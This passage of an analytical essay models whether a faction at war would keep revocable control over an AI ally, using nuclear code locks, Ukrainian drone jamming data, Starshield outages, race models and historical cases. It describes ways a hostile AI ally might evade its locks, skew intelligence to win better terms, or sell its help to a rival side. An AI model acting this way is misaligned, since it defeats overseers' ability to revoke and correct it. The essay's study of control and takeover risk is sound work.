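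According to Blair, this changed because the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. The safeguard against an unauthorised launch had been that the two officers watched each other, so the command replaced it with new panels that needed a code from higher authority. The military thus accepted a real lock when the lock let it use fewer people. A faction might likewise find that an AI ally's commanders put up with expiring licences more readily if the licences let them send most of the data centre's guards to the front.

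Air Force Global Strike Command explains that the enabling codes now come from outside the launch crew. The code arrives in the same message as the launch order, so the lock does little extra harm to readiness, since a crew without the code has no order to carry out either. A faction could likewise send its AI ally each day's permission with that day's tasks. It would lose little fighting power if the ally needs new instructions every day anyway.

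The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because these weapons had the least reliable communications. A submerged boat is difficult to reach, and an enemy might destroy the transmitters first. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to cooperate. In the 1990s, it began requiring a code from outside the submarine.

American commanders also measure how well the "always" side works. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes a requirement to test how likely crews are to receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. A faction could test its licences in a similar way, by recording how often permission reaches each site in time during an exercise with heavy jamming.

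Some restrictions work without any message. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes environmental sensors alongside the coded locks. A missile warhead, for example, can stay unarmed until it detects the acceleration of a launch. An attack drone could similarly stay unarmed until its own instruments placed it beyond the front line. This would protect the faction's headquarters without reducing the drone's working time, as long as neither the enemy nor the AI ally could make the instruments give false readings.

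A lock disrupts an AI ally more than a warhead, because the AI is in constant use and loses output with every missed renewal, while a warhead sits in storage for decades. Unlike a warhead, an AI ally might also try to get round its lock by watching how the crews handle their codes.

### What jamming does to Ukrainian drones

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how many fewer hits weapons score when they depend on a link. Both armies use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera through goggles. The enemy can jam the radio link, which usually makes the drone crash.

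Jajcay kept statistics for his team over six months in 2024 and 2025. The team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of flights, and enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. If the jammed drones had done as well as the rest, the team would have hit its target about 62 per cent of the time. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes grounded the team for hours, and they brought down another 3 per cent of flights when nobody had warned the pilots. If missions the team had to refuse in advance are counted, its success rate was between 20 and 30 per cent.

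Ukrainian engineers responded by giving the drone onboard software that can finish the attack without the pilot. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and confirms what to hit, then the software locks on to the image and steers. CSIS reports that drones typically recognise targets from about one kilometre away, while the portable jammers that protect valuable equipment work within 200 to 300 metres. The drone can therefore lock on before it loses the signal. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds.

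CSIS puts the hit rate at 70 to 80 per cent with this guidance, against 10 to 20 per cent without it, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Skilled pilots already reached 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so the guidance roughly doubles their hit rate.

There is some reason to doubt the upper figure. In July 2024, well before the technology was common, a Ukrainian official predicted about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By March 2025 developers claimed to have reached it, but frontline commanders reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of the original article. Many of the people CSIS interviewed were officials and manufacturers, who had reasons to be optimistic. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described only limited uses of AI in both armies'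 drones.

The soldiers' later choices are better evidence that onboard guidance helps. A pilot told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Axe writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that onboard guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026. The longer-range drones have been striking supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front since the spring. A true hit rate somewhat below 70 per cent would still explain why units wanted the software.

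Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still steer drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) found that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine seems to have recovered many of the hits it was losing to jamming by granting drones well under a minute of autonomy after a person has chosen the target.

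A faction could give its AI ally's drones the same narrow grant. One widely used Ukrainian targeting module needs a PIN code before each mission, mainly to stop the enemy from using captured drones. A faction could require the launch crew to enter a new code before every flight. Jamming could not remove that permission mid-flight, and the faction could revoke it by telling the crews to stop entering codes.

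Recalling a drone already in flight is much harder, because the landing receivers face the same jammers. If the drone lands when it receives a command, a jammer can block the command and the drone will fly on. If it lands when it loses a signal, the enemy's jammer will bring it down. The faction has to choose between these risks. It might accept being unable to recall a drone for a forty-minute flight, but that is harder to justify for longer flights. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. At 160 kilometres an hour, such a drone would take an hour and a half to fly 240 kilometres.

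A cable lets a pilot keep control of a drone without exposing it to radio jamming. Some drones unwind a fibre-optic thread that replaces the radio link, and the pilot can still abort the attack in its last seconds. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones that the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The thread can snag, though, and a drone that turns back or circles a target may tangle it and go out of control. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool now costs around $2,500, up from around $300. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

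Ukraine's onboard software is a small program that recognises vehicles and steers, and nobody suspects it of hidden aims. Its hit rates show what a faction gives up by insisting on a live link, but they don't show that an AI ally could safely operate without one. They also strengthen the case for keeping the ally in the rear and giving the drones only a small program, provided the ally had no part in writing it.

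### When someone else cuts the link

Cook (2026) recalls in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early March 2025 to force progress in peace talks. The pause lasted about a week, until March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the pause, Ukraine had less help finding targets for its HIMARS launchers, and the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to an American government service for commercial images.

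That week Russian troops broke through Ukrainian positions in Kursk, a Russian region where Ukraine had held territory since the previous August. Some Ukrainian soldiers and officials blamed the pause. But Russian drones had been attacking the main supply road for weeks, and the defenders were badly outnumbered. The pause probably made a bad position worse, although the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

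The episode lasted about as long as the five-day outage in the licence example, but a longer licence would not have helped, because a satellite image of a missile launcher is useless once the launcher has moved, even if permission issued the same day is still valid. An army whose AI ally finds its targets from a rear data centre would face the same problem if the enemy cut the link to the front, however many days remained on the ally's licence.

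Ukraine faced a similar problem in October 2026 with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. Ukrainian drones began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, which halved the top speed of some of the most widely used models. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX imposed the limit overnight, without warning, at the request of the White House. Others blamed Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, but he denied responsibility. In November SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions, only a technical issue.

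The restriction had a measurable effect. Between October 14 and 24, the share of Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 77 per cent to about 74, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported in *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). That period is short, and the Russians may also have changed their tactics. The drop was probably small because Ukraine had other defences, including F-16 fighters and gun turrets. Using them consumed scarce missiles and wore down aircraft, which the interception rate doesn't measure.

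Even a gap of three percentage points matters in a large attack. Service returned to normal on October 24, but Ukraine's president, Zelensky, reported new disruptions in November and said they were helping Russian drones hit electrical substations. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month. If Russia launched all 6,500 and the same gap held, about 195 more would get through.

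The threat of a cut can also serve as pressure. Political Wire's *Starlink Limits Disrupt Ukrainian Air Defenses* (2026) quotes a report that Zelensky had warned that Trump was threatening to end intelligence sharing again. Kyiv also said it went several days in October without vital American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles. Washington denied withholding it.

Ukraine was the borrower in all these cases. A faction would be the lender to its AI ally, but it may still send the ally's permissions over someone else's satellites. A foreign company could then stop a fail-closed system by changing a setting, and the faction might spend days finding out whether the cause was policy, jamming or a fault. The faction should send permissions by at least two routes with different owners.

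### The price for each task

The table below applies the licence formula to four tasks. The link conditions are invented, but they range roughly from a buried cable to a machine that is silent for days.

| Task | Average contact and outage | Licence, which is also the longest revocation delay | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and planning in a rear data centre | 1,000 hours up, 2 hours down | 1 hour | 0.1% |
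| Planning at a headquarters under jamming | 20 hours up, 4 hours down | 12 hours | 0.8% |
| Short-range attack drone | None needed after launch | One 40-minute flight | None |
| Undersea drone that surfaces to report | 1 hour up, 72 hours down | 14 days | 0.9% |

With an hour-long licence, the rear data centre loses about ten hours of work a year. Analysis can usually wait that long, and couriers or a second cable can limit the damage from a deliberate attack. People also have time to check a plan before anyone acts on it. A faction that refused revocable terms here would gain almost no fighting power.

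The ordinary loss of fighting power is still small at the headquarters under jamming, but a long blackout could leave officers without their AI ally during a battle. The faction can reduce that loss by keeping a human staff that practises working without the AI. This staff is expensive because most of the time it duplicates work that the AI does faster.

Crews handle each short-range drone before every flight, so the faction can renew permission at launch without losing working time. If it requires a live link all the way to the target, it loses some hits, and in Ukraine it could lose half or more. Letting the drone fly the last 36 seconds without a link recovers most of those hits, but nobody can recall the drone during that time.

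Revocable terms would reduce fighting power most in the undersea drone. With a 12-hour licence, the drone would be idle about 83 per cent of the time. With a 14-day licence, it would work almost continuously, but a hostile AI ally on board could keep using its weapons for up to two weeks after the faction had decided to stop it. The faction could instead fit an ordinary autopilot, which would follow a fixed route and attack only the kinds of ship on a list. The autopilot would fight less well than the AI ally, and that difference is the fighting power the faction would lose by insisting on revocable terms.

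## Would a side facing defeat accept that cost?

A side facing defeat would often drop revocable terms, because doing so might multiply its chance of winning. It would have good reason to keep them only if it thought losing control to its AI ally was much worse than losing the war, or if it had bound itself to them before the war began.

### A model of the choice

Suppose the war can end in three ways. Victory with the faction still in control is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and a victory after which the AI ally takes control is worth *a*. Here *w* is the chance that the faction wins (not the warning time in the test of revocability), and *q* is the chance that it loses control after winning. A grant is then worth

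*w*(1 − *q* + *qa*).

The invented figures below compare two factions, each choosing between revocable and irrevocable terms.

| Faction | Terms | *w* | *q* | Value if *a* = 0 | Value if *a* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Revocable | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Evenly matched | Irrevocable | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Facing defeat | Revocable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Facing defeat | Irrevocable | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

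If *a* is 0, the faction considers rule by its AI ally exactly as bad as defeat. In that case, the evenly matched faction narrowly prefers revocable terms, while the one facing defeat more than doubles its prospects by giving them up.

The choice depends on the ratio between the two chances of winning. With *a* at 0, irrevocable terms are better if they multiply the chance of winning by more than 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. They multiply it by 1.2 for the evenly matched faction, which is too little, and by 3 for the other. A faction with low odds may still do better with revocable terms. If irrevocable terms raised its chance of winning from 10 per cent to only 12 per cent, they would be worth 0.084, compared with 0.09 for revocable terms.

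A side with low odds has more room to multiply them, though. A side with a 10 per cent chance of winning could in principle multiply it by ten, while a side with an 80 per cent chance can multiply it by 1.25 at most and so, at these risks, would never accept irrevocable terms.

If *a* is −2, the desperate faction's choice reverses, because irrevocable terms would now have to multiply its chance of winning by seven to be worth accepting. The two options are equal when *a* is −1.5, so the faction refuses irrevocable terms only if it thinks losing control is worse than defeat by more than one and a half times the difference between defeat and victory. A government fighting over a border province would probably think so, since it would still have a country after losing the war, but a government that expects the enemy to exterminate its people might not.

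Some factions might even prefer rule by their AI ally to rule by the enemy, which would make *a* positive. If *a* is above about 0.23, the evenly matched faction also chooses irrevocable terms.

The model's most serious omission is harm after a defeat. An AI ally that holds its own weights could survive the faction's surrender and take control later. If the chance of this is *q* whether the faction wins or loses, the grant is worth *w*(1 − *q*) + *qa*. With *a* at −2, revocable terms are then worth −0.11 to the desperate faction and irrevocable terms −0.39, so it would do better to surrender without an AI ally. The value of *a* at which the two kinds of terms are equal moves from −1.5 to −0.6. But a cabinet that regards anything after its surrender as the victor's problem will ignore this harm, and it may not count the harm to neutral countries either.

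The model also treats defeat as a single outcome, but a faction might negotiate a tolerable peace before its army collapses. It also takes *w* and *q* as known, but an ally that supplies the intelligence could make the front look close to collapse to get better terms.

### Leaders with nothing left to lose

The people who decide on a grant may weigh defeat differently than the people they govern do. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may escalate a failing war, because a victory could save him and a worse defeat would do him little further harm. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

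Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat such gambling as a problem of oversight, since a head of state knows far more about a foreign intervention than the citizens do. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader may gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model, the leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of a majority that judges him by the war's outcome.

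Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1, the leader needs at least 0.5 to stay in office, and the war is heading for 0.3. If he carries on, he will certainly lose office. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 0.6 has the same average, but it keeps him in office half the time. His people would be better off if they could promise not to punish him for a moderate defeat. Goemans and Fey point out that he can't believe such a promise, because the public has no reason to keep it once the defeat has happened.

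Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision of January 9, 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking merchant ships without warning. German leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, had resisted the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked him where he expected to be by autumn without the submarines. Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's rulers needed large gains to reward the population for its sacrifices because they were unwilling to offer political reform instead. The United States entered the war that April, and the German monarchy fell in November 1918. Goemans and Fey chose the case deliberately and accept that it cannot replace a test on many wars.

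A leader could make the same gamble with an AI ally. Suppose he expects the enemy to execute him but thinks an AI ally in control would keep him on as a figurehead. His *a* might be 0.5 while his people's is −2. At the desperate odds above, irrevocable terms are worth 0.255 to him and revocable terms 0.095. To his people, irrevocable terms are worth 0.03 and revocable terms 0.07. He would make an irrevocable grant that his people would reject, even though he agreed with them about every probability.

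### Do people take more risks when they are losing?

Psychology gives another reason to expect a losing side to make risky grants. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92 per cent of people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000.

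Those people made hypothetical choices alone and knew the odds, whereas a war cabinet decides as a group and has to guess the odds. Critics such as the political scientist Jack Levy have also stressed that it is hard to establish what a leader counts as a loss. A president who has already accepted the loss of a province may regard holding the present line as a gain. Historians who choose afterwards the starting point from which losses are measured can make the theory fit almost any decision.

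A recent experiment suggests that the rival's behaviour may matter more than a person's general willingness to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

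People chose unsafe moves about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this link was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The players also had far less at stake than a country facing defeat.

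### How rivalry erodes caution

Models of AI development races show how rivals can give up precautions that each would otherwise take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known one. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

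A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It falls to zero if enmity is halved and rises to 80 per cent if there are five teams. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

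Enmity in this model corresponds to *a* in the choice model. An *a* of 0 corresponds to an enmity of 1, because the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and an *a* of −2 corresponds to an enmity of one-third. War raises enmity, which makes people careless about everything except the enemy.

How far behind a side is also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a state with little hope of winning tends to give up, while a capable one slightly behind a bitter rival cuts corners on safety. Irrevocable terms may therefore tempt a faction most when it is losing but its AI ally could still turn the war around. A military developer in that position fits a scenario in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which warns of such a group using its technology in a "desperate attempt" to overthrow its competitors.

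These results depend on what each side knows and expects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. Armstrong and his colleagues found that ignorance made teams safer, so secrecy could make restraint harder or easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the assumption that racing is in each side's interest, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. This objection is weaker once two sides are at war, but a faction should still expect the enemy to answer a generous grant with one of its own.

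### Two bidders for one ally

If the enemy could hire the same AI system, the faction has to compare the system's terms with what would happen if the system worked for the enemy. Shulman's escaped system would quickly point this out.

Suppose each of two sides has a 50 per cent chance of winning if neither hires the AI, and hiring it raises a side's chance to 70 per cent. The AI wants control, so it joins the side whose terms give it the higher *q*.

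When *a* is 0, the terms the faction would accept depend on whether the enemy could hire the AI. If the enemy couldn't, the faction would accept any terms for which 0.7(1 − *q*) is more than 0.5, which means a *q* of up to 29 per cent. If the enemy will hire the AI whenever the faction refuses, refusing leaves the faction with only a 30 per cent chance of winning, so it will accept any terms for which 0.7(1 − *q*) is more than 0.3. That means a *q* of up to 57 per cent, twice the risk it would accept without a rival bidder.

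Fear of a takeover would normally restrain the faction. With *a* at −2 and no rival bidder, it would accept a *q* of just under 10 per cent at most. With a rival bidder the limit is still 57 per cent, because a takeover harms the faction equally whichever side made the grant, so that harm cancels out when the faction compares the two cases. At that limit each side's expected payoff is −0.5, compared with 0.5 if neither had hired the AI.

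The bidding stays lower if the AI ally wants something other than control, such as the durable payments that some researchers propose for misaligned systems. If there are several AI systems and one buyer, the systems can also end up competing for the buyer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. A faction with a choice of capable systems could insist on revocable terms if the systems did not cooperate. But the threat to switch is believable only if the alternatives already work, as the Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude showed.

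### The Confederacy's late decision

For most of the American Civil War, the Confederacy refused to arm the people it enslaved, even as it ran out of soldiers. General Patrick Cleburne proposed doing so in January 1864, and President Jefferson Davis suppressed the idea. The Confederate Congress authorised enlisting enslaved men only on March 13, 1865, 27 days before Robert E. Lee surrendered his army.

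Slaveholders had gone to war to preserve slavery, and they could hardly have forced armed veterans back onto plantations. In the choice model, *q* was close to 1 and *a* was close to 0, so the grant was worth little to them however much it raised their chance of winning. By the time enough of them changed their minds, they had almost no chance of winning.

The law was also meant to keep the grant revocable. *Confederate Law Authorizing the Enlistment of Black Soldiers* (Confederate Adjutant and Inspector General's Office) allowed the President to ask owners for the services of enslaved men "for and during the war". It left the men's legal status unchanged unless both their owners and their states consented. If this raised too few troops, the President could call on the states for more, up to a quarter of the enslaved men of military age in any state. The army's order of March 23 was more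 generous. It allowed a man to enlist only if he consented and his master granted him, in writing, the rights of a freedman "as far as he may".

Civil War on the Western Border, a history website, notes that because the law did not promise freedom, it gave enslaved men little reason to support the Confederacy. Very few served, while hundreds of thousands of Black men served the Union, which had offered freedom. The revocable terms thus deprived the Confederacy of most of the help it was asking for.

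The comparison with an AI ally covers only the slaveholders' reasoning. The enslaved men had an obvious and just aim, their own freedom, whereas the faction cannot tell what its AI ally wants. But the Confederate case shows that a side can come close to defeat without making a grant that would destroy what it is fighting for. A faction fighting for self-government might be as reluctant to hand control to an AI.

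### The Bolsheviks and the tsar's officers

In the summer of 1918 the Bolsheviks were also close to defeat. Their enemies took Kazan in August, along with much of Russia's gold reserve. The new Red Army had few trained commanders, so its leader, Leon Trotsky, employed officers from the tsar's old army. Many of them wanted the Bolsheviks to lose.

The Bolsheviks conscripted about 48,000 former officers between 1918 and 1920. In 1918 they made up roughly three-quarters of the army's commanders. Each senior officer worked beside a commissar, a political supervisor who had to countersign his orders and could have him arrested. In September 1918 Trotsky ordered the army to record the officers' families so that it could seize the relatives of defectors. The records were patchy, and historians disagree about how often the authorities carried out the threat.

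Some officers betrayed the Bolsheviks anyway. Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the Eastern Front, mutinied in July 1918 and died within a day or so. Nikolai Vsevolodov, who commanded the Ninth Army, defected in June 1919. But most of the conscripted officers stayed, and the Bolsheviks won.

Dual command slowed decisions and caused quarrels. At Tsaritsyn in autumn 1918, Joseph Stalin and his allies refused to obey a former tsarist general whom Moscow had put in charge, and Lenin's government had to recall Stalin. At the party congress in March 1919, Lenin's side won approval for Trotsky's military policy by 174 votes to 95. Nobody can say how many battles the Bolsheviks lost because orders needed extra signatures, but they evidently thought the drawbacks bearable while they were losing.

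They also reduced their dependence on the old officers by training new ones. By 1921 former tsarist officers were only about a third of the commanders. In 1930 and 1931 the secret police arrested thousands of former officers, most of them innocent.

The Bolsheviks show that a desperate side can insist on control and still win, but their methods would work badly on an AI ally. An officer had one body, usually had a family within reach, and worked beside a commissar. The commissar could read a few dozen orders a day, but an AI ally directing 2,000 drones would issue far more than anyone could check. The officers also had limited bargaining power because they lived in Bolshevik territory, whereas an AI ally with copies elsewhere could offer its help to another side.

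Desperate sides have sometimes accepted much worse terms, as Alexios I did with Venice. A few famous cases are enough to show that some losing sides give in and others hold firm, but not to show how often each happens.

### Speed and restraint in peacetime

A state can put speed first even when it isn't losing. On January 9, 2026, seven weeks before the order to remove Claude, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy telling its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The department wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it created a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by law. It also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, the demand that Anthropic refused.

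The United States was nowhere near defeat, so the ratio in the choice model can't explain this. The strategy's stated reason is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the argument about rivalry. The strategy was also written with commercial models in mind, and the chance of losing control to one of them may have seemed very small. It neither defines imperfect alignment nor estimates its risk.

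The same strategy would make withdrawal easier in one respect, because it requires systems built from replaceable parts, with interfaces that another company could use without the original contractor's help. If Maven had been built that way, the Pentagon might have replaced Claude faster.

OpenAI took a very different position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each one. He quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control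 over its future.

Taken literally, that is a very low *a*. But a company that gives up a product does not face conquest, and such a statement is easier to make in peacetime. The call for every leading lab to accept the limits is more useful to a faction, because a shared limit would weaken the rivalry that makes each side abandon its own limits.

### What a government could fix before a war

Committing in advance to revocable terms does not help every government. Suppose a government puts *a* at 0 and expects even odds in half of its possible wars and desperate odds in the rest. By the figures in the first table, choosing its terms each time would be worth 0.33 on average, while committing to revocable terms would be worth 0.27, so this government would be right not to commit.

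A commitment helps if citizens fear that a future leader will gamble with their country to save himself. It can also help in a bidding war. If *a* is −2 and the faction has committed to never offering a *q* above 10 per cent, the enemy can hire the AI by offering slightly more. The faction's prospects are then about 0.16, which is poor but much better than the −0.5 it would have under unlimited bidding. If both sides had agreed not to hire the AI and kept their word, each would have 0.5.

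The commitment also has to survive a leader who wants to escape it. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to prepare in peace | How a desperate leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A law requiring expiry dates | Months | Repeal it or declare an emergency |
| Manual breakers and slow outgoing cables | Weeks or months | Send electricians to each site |
| A decryption key divided among institutions | Weeks | Replace or coerce enough of the holders |
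| A second AI system and practised human teams | Months | Send the people elsewhere and let the skills fade |
| Chips that need regular licences | Years | Give the AI ally control of the signing device |
| A treaty between possible enemies | Years | Break it in secret |

Laws are easy to pass, but they bind a losing government least, especially if they contain an exception for national defence like the one in the American leasing statute. Keeping breakers, cables and trained people in a rear data centre reduces fighting power only a little, and officers can practise with them before anyone depends on the AI ally. A leader could have the breakers removed, but he would need many people's help and would have to explain why.

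Work on licensed chips has to start early, and the chips restrain a desperate leader only if the government combines them with a rule that the owner can't lift before a fixed date. The rule would stay in force even if the AI ally were trustworthy and the enemy were outside the capital. A government should therefore use it only for the grants that would be most dangerous to lose control of, such as custody of the weights, and leave its commanders more freedom over short drone flights.

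A treaty is the only measure in the table that deals directly with rival bidders, and also the hardest to check. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a government could hire an AI ally with a few messages and run it in a data centre that looks the same as before.
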